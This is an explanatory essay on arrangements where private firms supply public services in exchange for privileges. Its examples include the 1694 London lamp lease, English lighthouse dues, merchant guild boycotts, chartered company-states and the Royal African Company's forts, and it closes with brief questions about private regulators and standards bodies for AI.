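# Private firms that supply public safety, security and standards in exchange for market position

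## The arrangement and its parts

In 1694 the City of London leased a private company the sole right to light its public places for 21 years, at £600 a year. A year later *An Act of Common Council of Lighting the Streets, Lanes, Courts, Alleys*, passed by the City's governing assembly, ordered ratepaying householders along those streets to hang out a lit candle on dark winter nights unless they came to terms with the company. The fine was a shilling for each default. The Act's stated purposes were security against thieves, the prevention of murder and the convenience of people passing.

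Governments have struck bargains of this kind for centuries, over forts, embassies, fire brigades, emergency radio networks and the inspection of dangerous industries. A company or trade body (the supplier) takes on a duty to deliver something the public needs. In exchange it receives a privilege, meaning a market advantage such as a monopoly or protection from lawsuits. A grantor, usually a government or a ruler, gives the privilege and can withdraw it. If the supplier does not deliver, it faces a consequence, most often the loss of the privilege.

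The London company's duty is clearest in its own advertising. *By Virtue of a Patent granted by King Charles II*, a sheet of July 1691, offers lamps that burn from six until midnight on every dark night between late September and late March, for a halfpenny a night. The company's privilege was the lease, and the shilling penalty strengthened it because subscribers were exempt. The City granted the lease under an Act of Parliament.

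The weak part of the arrangement was the consequence for failing to perform. Failure to pay the £600 is the only default that the Common Council's Act names as a ground for voiding the lease. The other terms were in separate articles between the City and the company, which may have included a clause about unlit lamps, but the Act itself does not oblige the company to light a lane where nobody subscribed. By 1713 the company had fallen behind with its payments. The City did not look for another supplier, and in 1716 it agreed a new lease at £400. A grantor that earns income from a privilege has a reason to leave it in place even if the streets are unlit.

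### Public goods, free riders and rent

Street lighting is a public good because one person's use does not diminish it and nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. A lamp outside one shop lights the road for everyone who walks by. Economists more often use the lighthouse as an example, though they dispute it. A free rider is someone who benefits from such a good without paying towards it. London had many free riders, and the London Museum holds a proclamation of 1690–91 about householders who persistently refused to light their houses, to pay for street lights or to pay the fine.

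The proclamation urges justices and constables to enforce the law, and the museum lists its maker as Simon Harcourt. The lamp company's advertisement lists a Simon Harcourt, clerk of the peace for Middlesex, among the patentees. They were probably the same man, in which case an official who called for stricter enforcement had a stake in a firm that would gain customers from it. According to the advertisement, householders who sign up are free of all trouble from the officers.

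In economics, rent is income above what a supplier needs to stay in business, and a supplier usually earns it because rivals cannot enter the market. Suppose the lamp company could have covered its oil, its wages and an ordinary return to shareholders on a farthing a night. If it charged a halfpenny because nobody else could put up a public lamp, the second farthing was rent. Candles limited how much rent the company could earn. It estimated that burning them for the same hours would cost a household a penny a night, so if it charged much more than that, a householder could go back to his lantern.

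Including the small signing-on fee, the 1691 tariff came to six shillings a house per year. At that price, two thousand houses had to subscribe to cover the £600 owed to the City, before the company bought any oil. Some of whatever rent the privilege created therefore went to the City's treasury instead of paying for lamps.

In London, the company sold what the public needed. In other cases, a supplier earns its rent in one business, such as importing pepper, and owes a duty in another, such as keeping up a fort. Outsiders then find it much harder to tell whether the supplier is spending enough of the rent on the duty.

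### What it is not

The arrangement most resembles ordinary procurement, in which the government pays a firm in money. London moved towards procurement in 1744, when the City told each ward to contract out the lighting, cleaning and repair of its own lamps. The cost of procurement appears in a budget, and someone has to approve it. A privilege need not cost the treasury anything, and may bring money in, because the cost falls on the supplier's customers and the firms that the privilege shuts out. This appeals to grantors, but it also means that nobody may ever add up what the service costs.

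A licence only permits a firm to trade. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how medieval rulers gave guilds exclusive rights to a trade, and how modern states register doctors, lawyers and securities brokers and can punish misconduct by striking them off. The modern licence and the arrangement defined here can both be enforced by taking away what was granted, but they differ in what the holder gets and owes. Anyone who qualifies can have a medical licence, so it brings less rent than membership of a closed guild did. The doctor owes good conduct in her own practice but no separate service to the public. This distinction is less clear when a government caps the number of licences.

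Philanthropy involves no privilege. A merchant who lights the lane beside his warehouse out of goodwill may stop when he likes, and he has no privilege to lose by stopping.

Plain self-regulation also falls outside the arrangement, because firms write rules for themselves and get nothing from the state in return. Hadfield counts voluntary self-regulation and self-auditing among the methods that regulators of complex technologies had turned to by about 2000. She objects to their use in AI because governments have left private companies and industry-led standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA for American stockbrokers, is a more formal version. It is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor. Such an organisation becomes part of the arrangement only when the state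 grants it a privilege, such as compulsory membership, which makes its dues close to a tax.

### Five kinds of privilege

The privileges differ mainly in who ends up paying.

The classic form of market position is exclusive trade. According to Devecka's *Raisins d'Etat*, the Levant Company held a monopoly on English trade with the Ottoman Empire from 1592 until 1803, with short interruptions. The company also paid the salary of the English ambassador in Constantinople, who represented the crown. The cost of a monopoly falls on customers, who pay higher prices, and on the traders whom the charter excludes.

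A compulsory levy is easier to see, because those who pay it can read the rate and ask what the money is spent on. The Levant Company also had a levy. In 1643 Parliament recognised its right to charge duties on goods carried to and from the Levant under the English flag, including foreign merchants' goods, and the proceeds supported the embassy.

The third kind is a scarce public asset that the state could have sold or used itself, such as land or radio spectrum. AT&T received the use of spectrum, among other things, for building FirstNet, the American network for emergency services. The public gives up whatever else the asset would have brought in.

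Sometimes the firm sells a certificate that the law requires others to buy. London's shilling penalty was a milder version, since a householder could always burn his own candle. Credit rating agencies had a stronger version wherever financial rules required a rating. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed one for AI. In their scheme, a government sets outcomes, for example that a model must not raise the risk of someone outside a government building a bioweapon above what existing tools already allow. It then licenses several competing private regulators to turn those outcomes into technical requirements. Each AI developer picks a regulator and must meet its requirements, so the purchase is compulsory but no seller has a monopoly. Because developers might choose lenient regulators, the scheme requires regulators to keep proving to the government that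 their methods achieve the outcomes.

The last kind is relief from liability or from competition law. A common form is the safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a firm from specified liability if it meets stated conditions. Such relief requires no customers and no budget. The burden falls on people who suffer harm and cannot sue or, with relief from competition law, on buyers if firms that meet to agree on safety rules also agree on other matters.

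Grants often combine more than one kind of advantage. The lamp company had an exclusive right and a penalty that pushed people to use its service, and the Levant Company had a monopoly and a levy.

### The company-state

The largest grants went to trading companies that also held powers of government. The historian Philip Stern calls these companies company-states. His book *The Company-State* (2011) treats the English East India Company as a government that collected taxes, looked after public health and made war well before its conquests of the mid-eighteenth century. Peers (2012), in a review of the book, mentions that the Company set up a town council at Madras in 1687, with a mayor and twelve aldermen, modelled on Plymouth's.

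*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) extends the term "company-state" to a class of companies that includes the Dutch East and West India Companies and the Hudson's Bay Company. Private investors owned them and expected a profit. A charter from a monarch or legislature gave each company a monopoly over certain goods in a certain region, and the right to hold courts, mint coins, collect taxes, keep an army and navy, and make war and peace with non-European powers. By the late eighteenth century, the Dutch East India Company's governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands.

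Why would a ruler hand over so much? Mostly because the ruler could not have done the job. Early modern states had little money, and what they had arrived unreliably; England became the first major state with a permanent public debt only in 1694, the year of the London lamp lease. They had few administrators either, and even at home many relied on tax farming, in which private contractors buy the right to collect the taxes. An overseas venture needed investors who would wait years for a return and bear the losses in between, and Phillips and Sharman argue that a monopoly was the cheapest reward a ruler could offer them. (The lamp lease has something of this too. It rested on an Act to relieve the orphans and other creditors to whom the City owed money.)

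Distance made direct rule even worse. Portugal ran its Asian trade through crown officials on three-year terms, who had no stake in the revenue and spent much of their time diverting it to themselves. The king still had to pay for protection, his forces lacked what they needed, and the Dutch company took Malacca and Ceylon from him in the first half of the seventeenth century. The companies also had trouble controlling their employees overseas, but they used better methods. The English East India Company let its employees trade on their own account while working for it. The Hudson's Bay Company offered bonuses and promotions, searched its supply ships and opened private letters.

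A ruler too weak to do the job was also badly placed to check whether the company was doing it. Hadfield bases her case for private regulators on a similar weakness, a lack of knowledge rather than money, since most of what anyone knows about how advanced AI models behave is held by the firms that build them. If she is right, a government that licenses private regulators because it lacks expertise will need some of that expertise to supervise them.

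Some French imitations of the successful chartered companies failed. French kings promised investors a monopoly, control of the management, safe capital, limited liability and freely saleable shares, and then, according to Phillips and Sharman, broke every one of those promises. The shares became so unattractive that nobles could settle fines by buying them. Investors fund a duty only if they expect to keep the privilege that comes with it. A seventeenth-century writer whom Phillips and Sharman quote doubted that merchants could achieve anything for the common good in "a precarious and momentary Possession of their Rights and Privileges". Yet the grantor controls a supplier mainly by threatening to take the privilege away. It is therefore hard to write a charter that is secure enough to attract investors but still lets the grantor revoke it.

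The companies' public duty was to the ruler and, at a stretch, to other merchants of the same nation, as with the forts that the Royal African Company kept in West Africa. They owed no such duty to the people they governed or fought, so a company could harm those people and still perform well by the grantor's own measure. Phillips and Sharman note that the companies used violence extensively wherever they could get away with it, sometimes with genocidal effects, and that the Dutch West India Company rebuilt itself after 1674 on the slave trade.

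The form depended on a weak home state and on trade profits that exceeded the cost of soldiers and administration. Neither condition lasted. For most of the eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company spent more on governing its territory than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt.

### The questions to ask

Designing or judging one of these arrangements involves a series of questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

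1. Does the supplier need a privilege at all, or would it provide the function anyway, or for a fee?
2. If it needs one, which kind, and how large?
3. Can the grantor define the duty so that somebody can measure whether the supplier delivers it?
4. Who polices the firms, and can an industry be trusted to police its own members?
5. What happens when the cost of the duty outgrows the value of the privilege?
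6. If the supplier fails, will the grantor really withdraw the privilege, or will it rescue the supplier, and who takes over the work?

For AI, the arrangement raises four questions. What testing and security do developers already supply without any privilege? What would a standards body like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in late 2026 receive, and what would it owe? On what terms, if any, should a certificate protect a developer from lawsuits? How can an outsider tell a safety requirement from a barrier to competitors?

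## Deciding whether a supplier needs a privilege: lighthouses and merchant guilds

A government that grants a privilege to a supplier that doesn't need it gives away rent and gets nothing in return. But some suppliers do need one. A lighthouse owner has to collect money from ships that can see the light whether they pay or not. Merchants in a foreign port have to leave together when the ruler robs one of them, but each can profit by staying. (Adam Smith accepted a temporary monopoly for a different reason, the risk of opening a new trade.) Economists have argued over both cases for decades, mostly about how much the privilege contributed.

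### Who paid for English lighthouses

John Stuart Mill thought nobody would build a lighthouse for profit without a compulsory levy, because nobody can make a ship pay at sea. A century later, Paul Samuelson's textbook listed lighthouses among the things governments naturally provide. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, complained that no economist had made a comprehensive study of lighthouse finance, and studied the English history himself.

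From 1566 Trinity House, a seamen's guild with a royal charter, had the right to set up seamarks. It wanted to be the only lawful builder of lighthouses but disliked spending its own money on them. Between 1610 and 1675 it built none, while private individuals built at least ten. A would-be builder gathered signatures from shipowners and shippers who said they wanted the light and would pay for it. He took the petition to the Crown, which granted him a patent to build the light and charge the ships that presumably benefited. Sir Edward Coke told Parliament in 1621 that such promoters "pretend publique profit, intende private".

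An agent in port, often a customs official, charged each ship by the ton for every light it had passed on its voyage. At the Skerries, a group of rocks off Anglesey, the rate was a penny a ton for domestic ships and twopence for foreign ones (Candela and Geloso 2018, *The lightship in economics*).

Coase counted 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, of which private individuals and organisations ran 22 and had built 34. By 1834 there were 56 lighthouses, but only 14 were still in private hands, because Trinity House was building new lights and buying out private owners. After an Act of 1836 it bought the rest for just under £1.2 million. The Skerries light alone cost it £445,000. The tower had cost about £3,000 to build, but Parliament had granted its owners the dues in perpetuity. Trinity House borrowed to pay for the purchases, and shipowners got no reduction in their dues until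 it had repaid the loans in 1848.

Coase concluded that private enterprise could supply lighthouses. In his account, the government only established and enforced a property right.

### A business or a delegated tax?

Coase's critics start from the fact that this property right was a claim on other people's money. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, challenges his conclusion. She argues that the Crown set the dues, imposed them on shipowners, and helped the lighthouse owners collect them, with fines or prison if necessary. She infers that dues could be collected effectively only if they were compulsory. Block and Barnett (2009), in *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses*, agree with her conclusion about the English system, but they dispute her reasoning and think private firms could have supplied lights without the Crown's help.

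Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between private and government provision. A shipowner may fear that a lighthouse operator will raise the charge once the ship depends on the light. According to Van Zandt, the government can remove that fear by publishing a fixed schedule of charges and punishing anyone who departs from it, while the operator stays private. The patents went further by also forbidding competing lights within a certain distance.

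The critics are right that the dues were a compulsory levy that the Crown let private people keep, and Coase is right that private people put up the capital and bore the losses. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 on the first lighthouses on the Eddystone rocks, off Plymouth, and had taken in £4,000 when a storm in 1703 swept away the tower and killed him. Two other men then built a replacement on a 99-year lease that gave them all the profits in return for £100 a year.

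A grantor needs to know whether ships would have paid without compulsion, whether the dues are called a price or a tax. In 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin sought voluntary payments for a ship with two lanterns that they moored at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary. Their 14-year patent covered only their invention and gave them no power to collect dues. They left subscription sheets in London coffee houses before the ship went into service. Ships under 100 tons were to pay sixpence a voyage, those up to 200 tons a shilling, and larger ones 1s 6d. These rates were well below the usual lighthouse dues.

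Candela and Geloso estimate that the lightship cost between £298 and £345 a year to run, in 1832 prices. Full payment would have brought in at least £675, so Avery and Hamblin could cover their running costs if they collected about half. Trinity House petitioned against them, and the King revoked the patent in May 1732. The light was still in service that December.

This is the best evidence that a light could be funded by voluntary payments, but it is weaker than Candela and Geloso's conclusion suggests. The £675 is what ships might have paid, and their actual payments are unknown. The running costs also exclude construction. Avery later claimed to have spent £2,000 on fitting out, about £3,500 in 1832 prices. If all of that was construction, he would have needed nine to eleven years of full payment to recover it, though Candela and Geloso think the claim was inflated and probably included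 running costs. He gave the figure while negotiating with Trinity House for a patent to run the lightship on its behalf, which suggests that he did not want to rely on voluntary dues in the long run.

The Nore case is stronger evidence that when no private supplier comes forward, the cause may be a privilege that somebody else already holds. Trinity House tried to stop a cheaper competitor there because it believed that it alone had the right to collect dues. It had already opposed a plan for a floating light at the Nore in 1679.

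### Working out the toll

How far a supplier depends on compulsion can be worked out roughly from its costs and its traffic:

break-even toll = yearly cost ÷ (tonnage that passes × share of it that pays)

*Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021) assembles the accounts of English lights for 1831. The average private light cost £543 a year to maintain, and its owner spent another £731 collecting the dues, for a total of £1,274. It took in £6,666 at an average rate of 0.714 pence a ton. At 240 pence to the pound, that income implies about 2.24 million tons of shipping a year. If every ship paid, a toll of 0.14 pence a ton would cover those costs.

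The toll also has to cover construction. A modern lighthouse cost up to £6,000 around 1830. If the owner wanted a tenth of that each year for interest and wear, the yearly cost would rise to £1,874 and the break-even toll to 0.20 pence. Owners charged about three and a half times that toll.

The same figures imply that, at 0.714 pence a ton, an owner could have survived free riding as long as 28 per cent of the tonnage paid. That percentage is rough, because the averages come from slightly different sets of lights. It is also probably too high, because the port agents took a percentage and would have cost less if fewer ships had paid.

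So by 1831 the average private owner might have managed on voluntary payments, if roughly three ships in ten were willing to pay. Earlier owners were worse placed, because most of the private lights dated from the seventeenth century, when there was far less traffic. Foreign trade entering the port of London grew from 157,000 tons in 1702 to 621,000 in 1794. A levy that a builder needs at the start can become mostly rent a century later, and a grant in perpetuity, like the one for the Skerries, gives the grantor no occasion to reconsider whether the levy is still needed.

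### Why merchants needed each other

A medieval merchant in a foreign port needed the ruler to leave his goods alone and to stop other people from taking them. Around 1241, in Boston, Lincolnshire, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. A crowd of English merchants responded by beating and robbing the Flemings. A ruler who wanted trade would promise safety, but once the merchants had arrived he could save money by not protecting them, or take their goods himself.

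*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds emerged to make the ruler's promise believable. Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the full model.

In each period, x merchants visit a city and trade goods worth f(x). This value grows with x up to a peak at x*, the efficient volume of trade in the model. The ruler collects a tax of τ on each pound of trade and spends c on protection. If he leaves a merchant unprotected, he keeps the tax and saves c. He values future income, but less than present income, and γ is the value to him today of receiving one pound in every later period.

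As an invented example, let f(x) be 200x − x², so that trade peaks at £10,000 with 100 merchants. Let the tax be 10 per cent of trade, the cost of protection 5 per cent, and γ equal 4. At that peak, each merchant does £100 of trade, and the ruler saves £5 by abandoning one of them.

If the cheated merchant never comes back, the city's trade with the remaining 99 merchants is £9,999, only £1 less than before. The ruler loses five pence of net revenue per period, and those losses together are worth 20 pence to him today. He cheats because he gains £5 by doing so.

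At the peak of any such curve, an extra merchant adds nothing to the total (f′(x*) = 0), so losing one costs the ruler nothing. This holds whatever the tax, the cost of protection or the ruler's patience. If two of the merchant's friends leave with him, the ruler's loss rises to only £1.80, still well short of £5. With a very large number of small merchants, no fixed number of friends per victim makes the loss large enough.

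A boycott by everybody is different, because the ruler then loses the whole trade. In the example that is £500 of net revenue per period, worth £2,000 today. The guild may not hear of every abuse. Even if the chance of its finding out about one cheated merchant is only one in a hundred, the ruler's expected loss is £20, and cheating no longer pays. In general, the threat of a full boycott keeps the ruler honest at the efficient volume if

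c ≤ γ(τ − c)

The left side is what the ruler saves on each pound of trade by cheating, and the right side is the present value of the net tax on that pound, which he would lose in a boycott. The condition holds easily here because 0.05 is well below 0.20. It fails if the tax barely covers the cost of protection, since the ruler then has little to lose.

The weakness of a boycott is that it makes each remaining merchant valuable. When few are left, the ruler cannot afford to lose another, so he can promise safety to anyone who comes back and will keep the promise without any guild. He will deal honestly with y merchants, each of whom can threaten only to leave by himself, if

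c·f(y) ≤ γ(τ − c)·y·f′(y)

for that number of merchants and every smaller one. In the example this allows up to 85 merchants to trade safely during the boycott. Their trade comes to £9,775, so the leaking boycott deprives the city of only £225 per period. The ruler's loss is worth £45 today, or 45 pence once it is multiplied by the one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery. He goes back to cheating.

The guild therefore had to stop its own members from returning during a boycott, and it did this by threatening their privileges at home. A local guild usually had exclusive rights in its town, such as a monopoly of retail trade and freedom from tolls. A member who broke a boycott could lose his place in the guild and the income that came with it. Greif's chapter does not formally model this step, but the threat works only if the rent at home is worth more to the member than the profit from breaking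 the boycott. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied a ban could not sell, lodge, eat or ship his wool with the others.

In this arrangement the town is the grantor and the guild is the supplier. The guild must protect its members abroad, and the town's shoppers presumably pay for that protection through higher prices.

### What happened at Bruges

The history of the German merchants fits the model well. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign traders left Bruges in protest at their treatment and moved to Aardenburg. Two years later Bruges agreed to new terms. It then honoured them for the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not for the Germans, whose association in the city, the Kontor, could not punish a merchant in his home town.

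The German towns closed that gap. When Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of every Kontor. The Germans alone embargoed Bruges from 1307 to 1309 and succeeded. In 1358 the German towns, by now organised as the Hansa, embargoed Bruges again and threatened to exclude permanently any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered Cologne trading privileges to break the embargo, as the model predicts a ruler would. Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

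Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of the explanation. In their version of the model, a guild can sustain efficient trade without being able to punish members who break an embargo, but it must be able to restrict its membership. If they are right, exclusivity is still necessary, but for a different reason.

### Ogilvie's objection

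The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie sees the guilds' privileges mainly as a way for merchants and rulers to share rent at the expense of customers and excluded traders. *Social Capital and Collusion*, which she wrote with Roberta Dessí, disputes the 1994 model and the admiring view of guilds that other scholars built on it. Part of her evidence is that most merchants traded only locally, so most guilds were local too. A guild whose members never went abroad had no foreign ruler to boycott, so its monopoly needs some other explanation.

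Greif's chapter gives two arguments against cartel theories of guilds in general. Powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, which is hard to explain if guilds existed only to shift gains from rulers to merchants. A cartel should also reduce trade to raise prices, but trade grew where merchants obtained security. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. After a security agreement in 1161 it reached 1,057 lire, although the agreement cut customs duties only slightly.

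This is evidence against a theory in which merchants take from rulers. It is weaker evidence against Ogilvie's theory, because a ruler who shares the rent has good reason to help a guild. The Genoese figures show that security was valuable, but they come from a treaty between political allies and are weak evidence on whether merchants needed exclusive rights at home. Greif concedes that towns often granted those rights for tax reasons. He also describes how the Hansa, once it was secure, crushed other groups of traders regardless of which was more efficient.

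The model gives good reason to think that merchants needed a credible collective threat, but weaker reason to think that they needed a home monopoly to support it. Both accounts may be true of the same guild at different times. If membership is valuable enough to hold a boycott together, members will want to defend it after the danger has passed. As states grew, rulers began to protect their merchants abroad through agreements with one another, and many guilds carried on even though there was less need for their protection.

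### Tax, fee or club

Before granting a privilege, a government can ask whether taxes, a user fee or a club would support the same function.

Taxes have one clear advantage over tolls as a way to fund a lighthouse. Guiding one more ship costs nothing, so Samuelson argued that any toll is wasteful if it keeps a ship away. This loss depends on the size of the toll. Dunn and colleagues cite figures that put light dues at 4 to 7 per cent of voyage costs in the eighteenth-century coal trade, which could well have deterred some voyages. By Coase's rough estimate, dues had fallen to under 1 per cent of the cost of running ships to and from Britain by 1971. Coase also preferred dues because the shipowners who paid them had a committee that examined the lighthouse budget, and he expected that scrutiny to disappear if the money came from the Treasury. A ruler with no tax revenue to spend doesn't have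 this choice, and the rulers who chartered trading companies were often in that position.

A user fee works if the supplier meets users somewhere and can charge them for other things at the same time, as English harbour authorities did. In 1831 they ran 38 lights without lighthouse patents, while Trinity House ran 39 and private owners ran 13. Parliament allowed the harbour authorities to charge ships that entered the harbour, and the fee paid for docks and piers as well as lights. Dunn and colleagues estimate that the authorities' maintenance costs were 44 per cent lower than those of comparable lights, and think that sharing the work with the rest of the harbour explains part of the saving.

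The fee can fund only lights near a harbour. Harbour lights reached about 10 miles on average and private lights about 17, and the owner of a tower on a remote rock has no harbour entrance at which to charge. A compulsory levy may be the only way to pay for such a tower privately. But the difficulty of collecting money does not justify the ban on competing lights that came with the patents, because a grantor can authorise a levy without granting a monopoly.

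A club can manage without a privilege if its members are few, know one another and can take their business elsewhere. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, from 5 to 10 per cent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the increase. Greif's chapter cites this as a case of collective retaliation that may have needed no formal organisation. German merchants from many small towns could not do the same in 1280.

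Four years later, the German towns added the threat of expulsion from the Kontore. Expulsion was closer to a club's penalty than to the loss of a retail monopoly, because it shut Bremen's merchants out of the association's own premises and protection abroad. The Kontore were not purely a club, since they relied on privileges from foreign rulers. But the Germans' most important improvement in discipline did not depend on a monopoly in anybody's home town.

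## Choosing and sizing the privilege: the Royal African Company's forts

Merchants spend little on a boycott threat until they carry it out, but a fort needs soldiers, gunpowder and repairs every year. In 1700 the Royal African Company held the thirteen English forts on the West African coast. English and then British governments supported these forts in different ways over eight decades. They began with a monopoly, then used a levy on other traders. After eighteen years without support, the forts received public money, and finally the government supported them through a company that any trader could join.

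The forts served the slave trade. Traders imprisoned Africans there before shipping them to the Americas, and enslaved people also worked in the forts, as records listed in The National Archives' *Company of Royal Adventurers of England Trading with Africa and successors* show. The "public" that the forts protected was English traders and, indirectly, the colonial planters who bought the captives. A method of payment that kept the forts in repair benefited these traders and planters and helped them harm the people they enslaved.

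Traders disagreed about whether they needed forts. When the House of Commons took evidence in March 1694, the company's former chief agent on the coast called forts essential, because Africans might attack and because every other European nation in the trade had forts. Richard Holder, who had traded to Guinea for twelve years, replied that warships were enough and that the forts protected only the company's own goods. Another captain, Robert Portin, had traded safely in places without forts, and thought a tax on all traders could pay for the forts.

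Paul points out in *The Maintenance of British Slaving Forts in Africa* that Parliament heard only about voyages that had succeeded. She also thinks that ship captains gained from the forts without using them. Fort officials gathered news of pirates, gave the navy a safe harbour, and knew the local rulers well enough to help a countryman in trouble. These services were public goods for the traders, but a fort's warehouse was useful only to the company. The case for a privilege therefore covers only part of a fort's cost.

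### A monopoly for a thousand years

The charter of 1672 gave the company a thousand-year monopoly on English trade with West Africa, and the company paid for the forts out of its trade. This arrangement burdened planters, who paid more for captives, English clothmakers, who had a single buyer for that market, and the merchants whom the charter excluded. Merchants who ignored the monopoly, whom the company called interlopers, could benefit from whatever safety the forts provided without paying for it. In the 1680s the company had a royal commission to seize their ships and cargoes.

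A monopoly can fund forts only while someone enforces it. The company lost its best means of enforcement when its governor, King James II, fled in 1688, according to Schools History's *Lifting of the Royal African Company monopoly*. By 1692 the company owed £153,413. In 1696 it asked Parliament for the right to dispose of the forts, a request that Paul calls a thinly veiled threat. The threat worked because the company owned the forts and most members of Parliament believed that the trade needed forts.

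### The ten per cent duty

Parliament opened the trade in 1698 and made the newcomers contribute to the company's forts. *An Act to settle the Trade to Africa* (British History Online) required the company to keep all its forts supplied with men, artillery and provisions, and allowed any English subject to trade if he paid ten per cent of the value of the goods he sent out. The company owed the same duty on its own goods. Each merchant declared his cargo on oath at a custom house, and the customs officer kept a twentieth of what he collected from the company's competitors. A merchant who sailed without declaring could lose his ship and cargo, and whoever informed on him received a third of the proceeds.

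The British Academy describes the duty as compensation for the lost monopoly. It was poor compensation because the company could lawfully spend the money only on forts, so the duty reimbursed part of their cost but provided no economic rent.

In return, the merchants who paid (known as separate traders) had a right to the same protection in the forts as the company's own people. But the company now also competed with them. It ordered its agents at Cape Coast Castle, the strongest English fort, to treat separate traders civilly but not to help them buy or sell. The Act also entitled the company to a copy of every customs declaration, so it could see what goods its rivals were sending to Africa and what they had cost.

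The company's share of the English trade fell from 88 per cent in 1690 to 8 per cent in 1701, according to *Settling the Trade to Africa* (Horrigan 2016), a study of the company's duty books. Between 1698 and 1709 separate traders shipped about 75,000 enslaved people to the Americas and the company about 18,000, a combined total of nearly 8,000 a year. The company alone averaged about 3,000 a year over the half-century from 1672. Interlopers had carried others before 1698, so ending the monopoly enlarged the slave trade by less than those two annual figures imply, but the increase was still large.

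The forts did not benefit in proportion. A 1709 pamphlet that favoured replacing the company claimed that the company had "nothing but Walls" and was always short of ammunition or men. The London books record only five company voyages in 1708 and 1709 together, two of which carried mostly supplies for the forts. By then the company owed over £300,000.

### How much trade a levy needs

Whether ten per cent was enough depends on the cost of the forts and on how much trade paid:

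trade needed = yearly cost of the forts ÷ (rate of duty × share left after collection × share of trade that pays)

Parliament later gave the company £10,000 for the forts in most years and £20,000 in one year, which gives a rough range for their cost. The duty on £100 of declared goods was £10, which left £9.50 after the customs officer took his twentieth.

| Yearly cost of the forts | Trade needed if everyone pays | Trade needed if a third evades |
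|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £105,000 | £158,000 |
| £20,000 | £211,000 | £316,000 |

Merchants declared much less trade than that. Horrigan finds that the London books recorded just over £52,500 in duty between 1699 and 1712, or about £4,000 a year. At ten per cent, that implies about £40,000 of declared goods a year, less than two-fifths of the trade needed to fund even the cheaper forts. Goods declared at other ports would add something to this.

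Horrigan believes that most merchants avoided registering their cargoes whenever they could. Only a small fraction of the ships in the outward books reappear in the inward ones, and even Samuel Bonham, a slave trader whose voyages are unusually easy to trace, registered a return cargo only about half the time. But the Act exempted much of what ships brought back, which weakens this evidence. It charged duty on imports only if they came from the northern part of the coast, and charged none on gold, silver or enslaved people.

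If a third of the dutiable trade did escape the duty, full payment would have raised yearly receipts from £4,000 to £6,000, still £4,000 short of the lower bill for the forts. Horrigan also cites a total of £53,741 raised against an estimated £273,172 needed. Collecting duty on the missing third would have brought that total to about £80,600, less than a third of the amount needed. Evasion could explain the whole gap only if about four-fifths of the trade had escaped.

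A grantor that expects a third of the trade to evade could set the duty at 15 per cent to collect the same sum. Honest merchants would then pay £15 on every £100 of goods while dishonest competitors still paid nothing, so more merchants would have reason to cheat. Applying the duty to more of the trade would have worked better. In a November 1709 letter, which British History Online summarises, separate traders reported selling people in Jamaica for £15 to £26 each. Even at the lowest of those prices, the 75,000 people they shipped would have sold for more than £1.1 million, and a tenth of that is twice what the London books recorded. Parliament wanted the plantations to have more captives, and it exempted the sales that could most easily have paid for the forts.

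The estimated bill is doubtful too. Paul observes that the company had reason to overstate its difficulties whenever it wanted help. In 1713 a printed *Extract out of the report of the Lords Commissioners of Trade* promised both the "fictitious and real accounts" of the duty. The Act had required the company to account for the money every year to an Exchequer official and to open its books to all traders, but apparently neither measure settled the matter. The separate traders had reason to call the bill too high. Without a figure that both sides accept, a grantor cannot tell whether a levy is too small or a supplier is padding its costs.

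### No levy, then public money

The Act was to last thirteen years, and then until the end of the next session of Parliament. The duty books stop on 12 July 1712. The company tried to have its position renewed, and its secretary and deputy governor wrote many of the petitions that clothworkers signed in its favour. The separate traders could not get an Act of their own through the House of Lords either, so the duty lapsed and Parliament did not replace it.

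For the next eighteen years the company kept the forts without a monopoly or a levy, and every other British trader could legally benefit from them without paying. Its trade revived for some years, helped by a contract to supply captives to the South Sea Company, which had the right to sell them in Spanish America. That business declined in the 1720s. By 1730, according to Adam Smith, the company was completely unable to maintain the forts.

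Parliament then paid £10,000 a year until 1743, £20,000 in 1744 and £10,000 in 1745, or £170,000 in all. This moved the cost to taxpayers, most of whom had no part in the trade, while the traders went on using the coast without contributing. In 1732 the company stopped carrying captives to the West Indies, so it had less reason to care whether the forts were useful to slave traders. The grants stopped after 1745, and the company went into liquidation in 1750.

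### The open company of 1750

The stated purpose of the Act of 1750, *An act for extending and improving the trade to Africa*, was to supply the colonies with enough enslaved Africans "at reasonable rates". It transferred the forts, with their stores and "castle slaves", to a new Company of Merchants trading to Africa. Anyone who traded there could join for forty shillings. Merchants in each of London, Bristol and Liverpool elected three of the nine committee members, and nobody could serve for more than three years in a row.

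The Act removed the conflict of interest that had spoiled the levy. The new company could not trade, issue shares or borrow, and its committee could not restrain anyone else's trade. It had to open its books to members and account every year to the government's commissioners for trade, who could dismiss committee members for misbehaviour.

The membership fee could not have paid for the forts. At forty shillings a member, the company would have needed 5,000 new members every year to raise £10,000. Parliament paid instead, usually granting about £13,000 a year, according to Smith. A merchant who never joined lost his vote but could still trade, so free riding continued.

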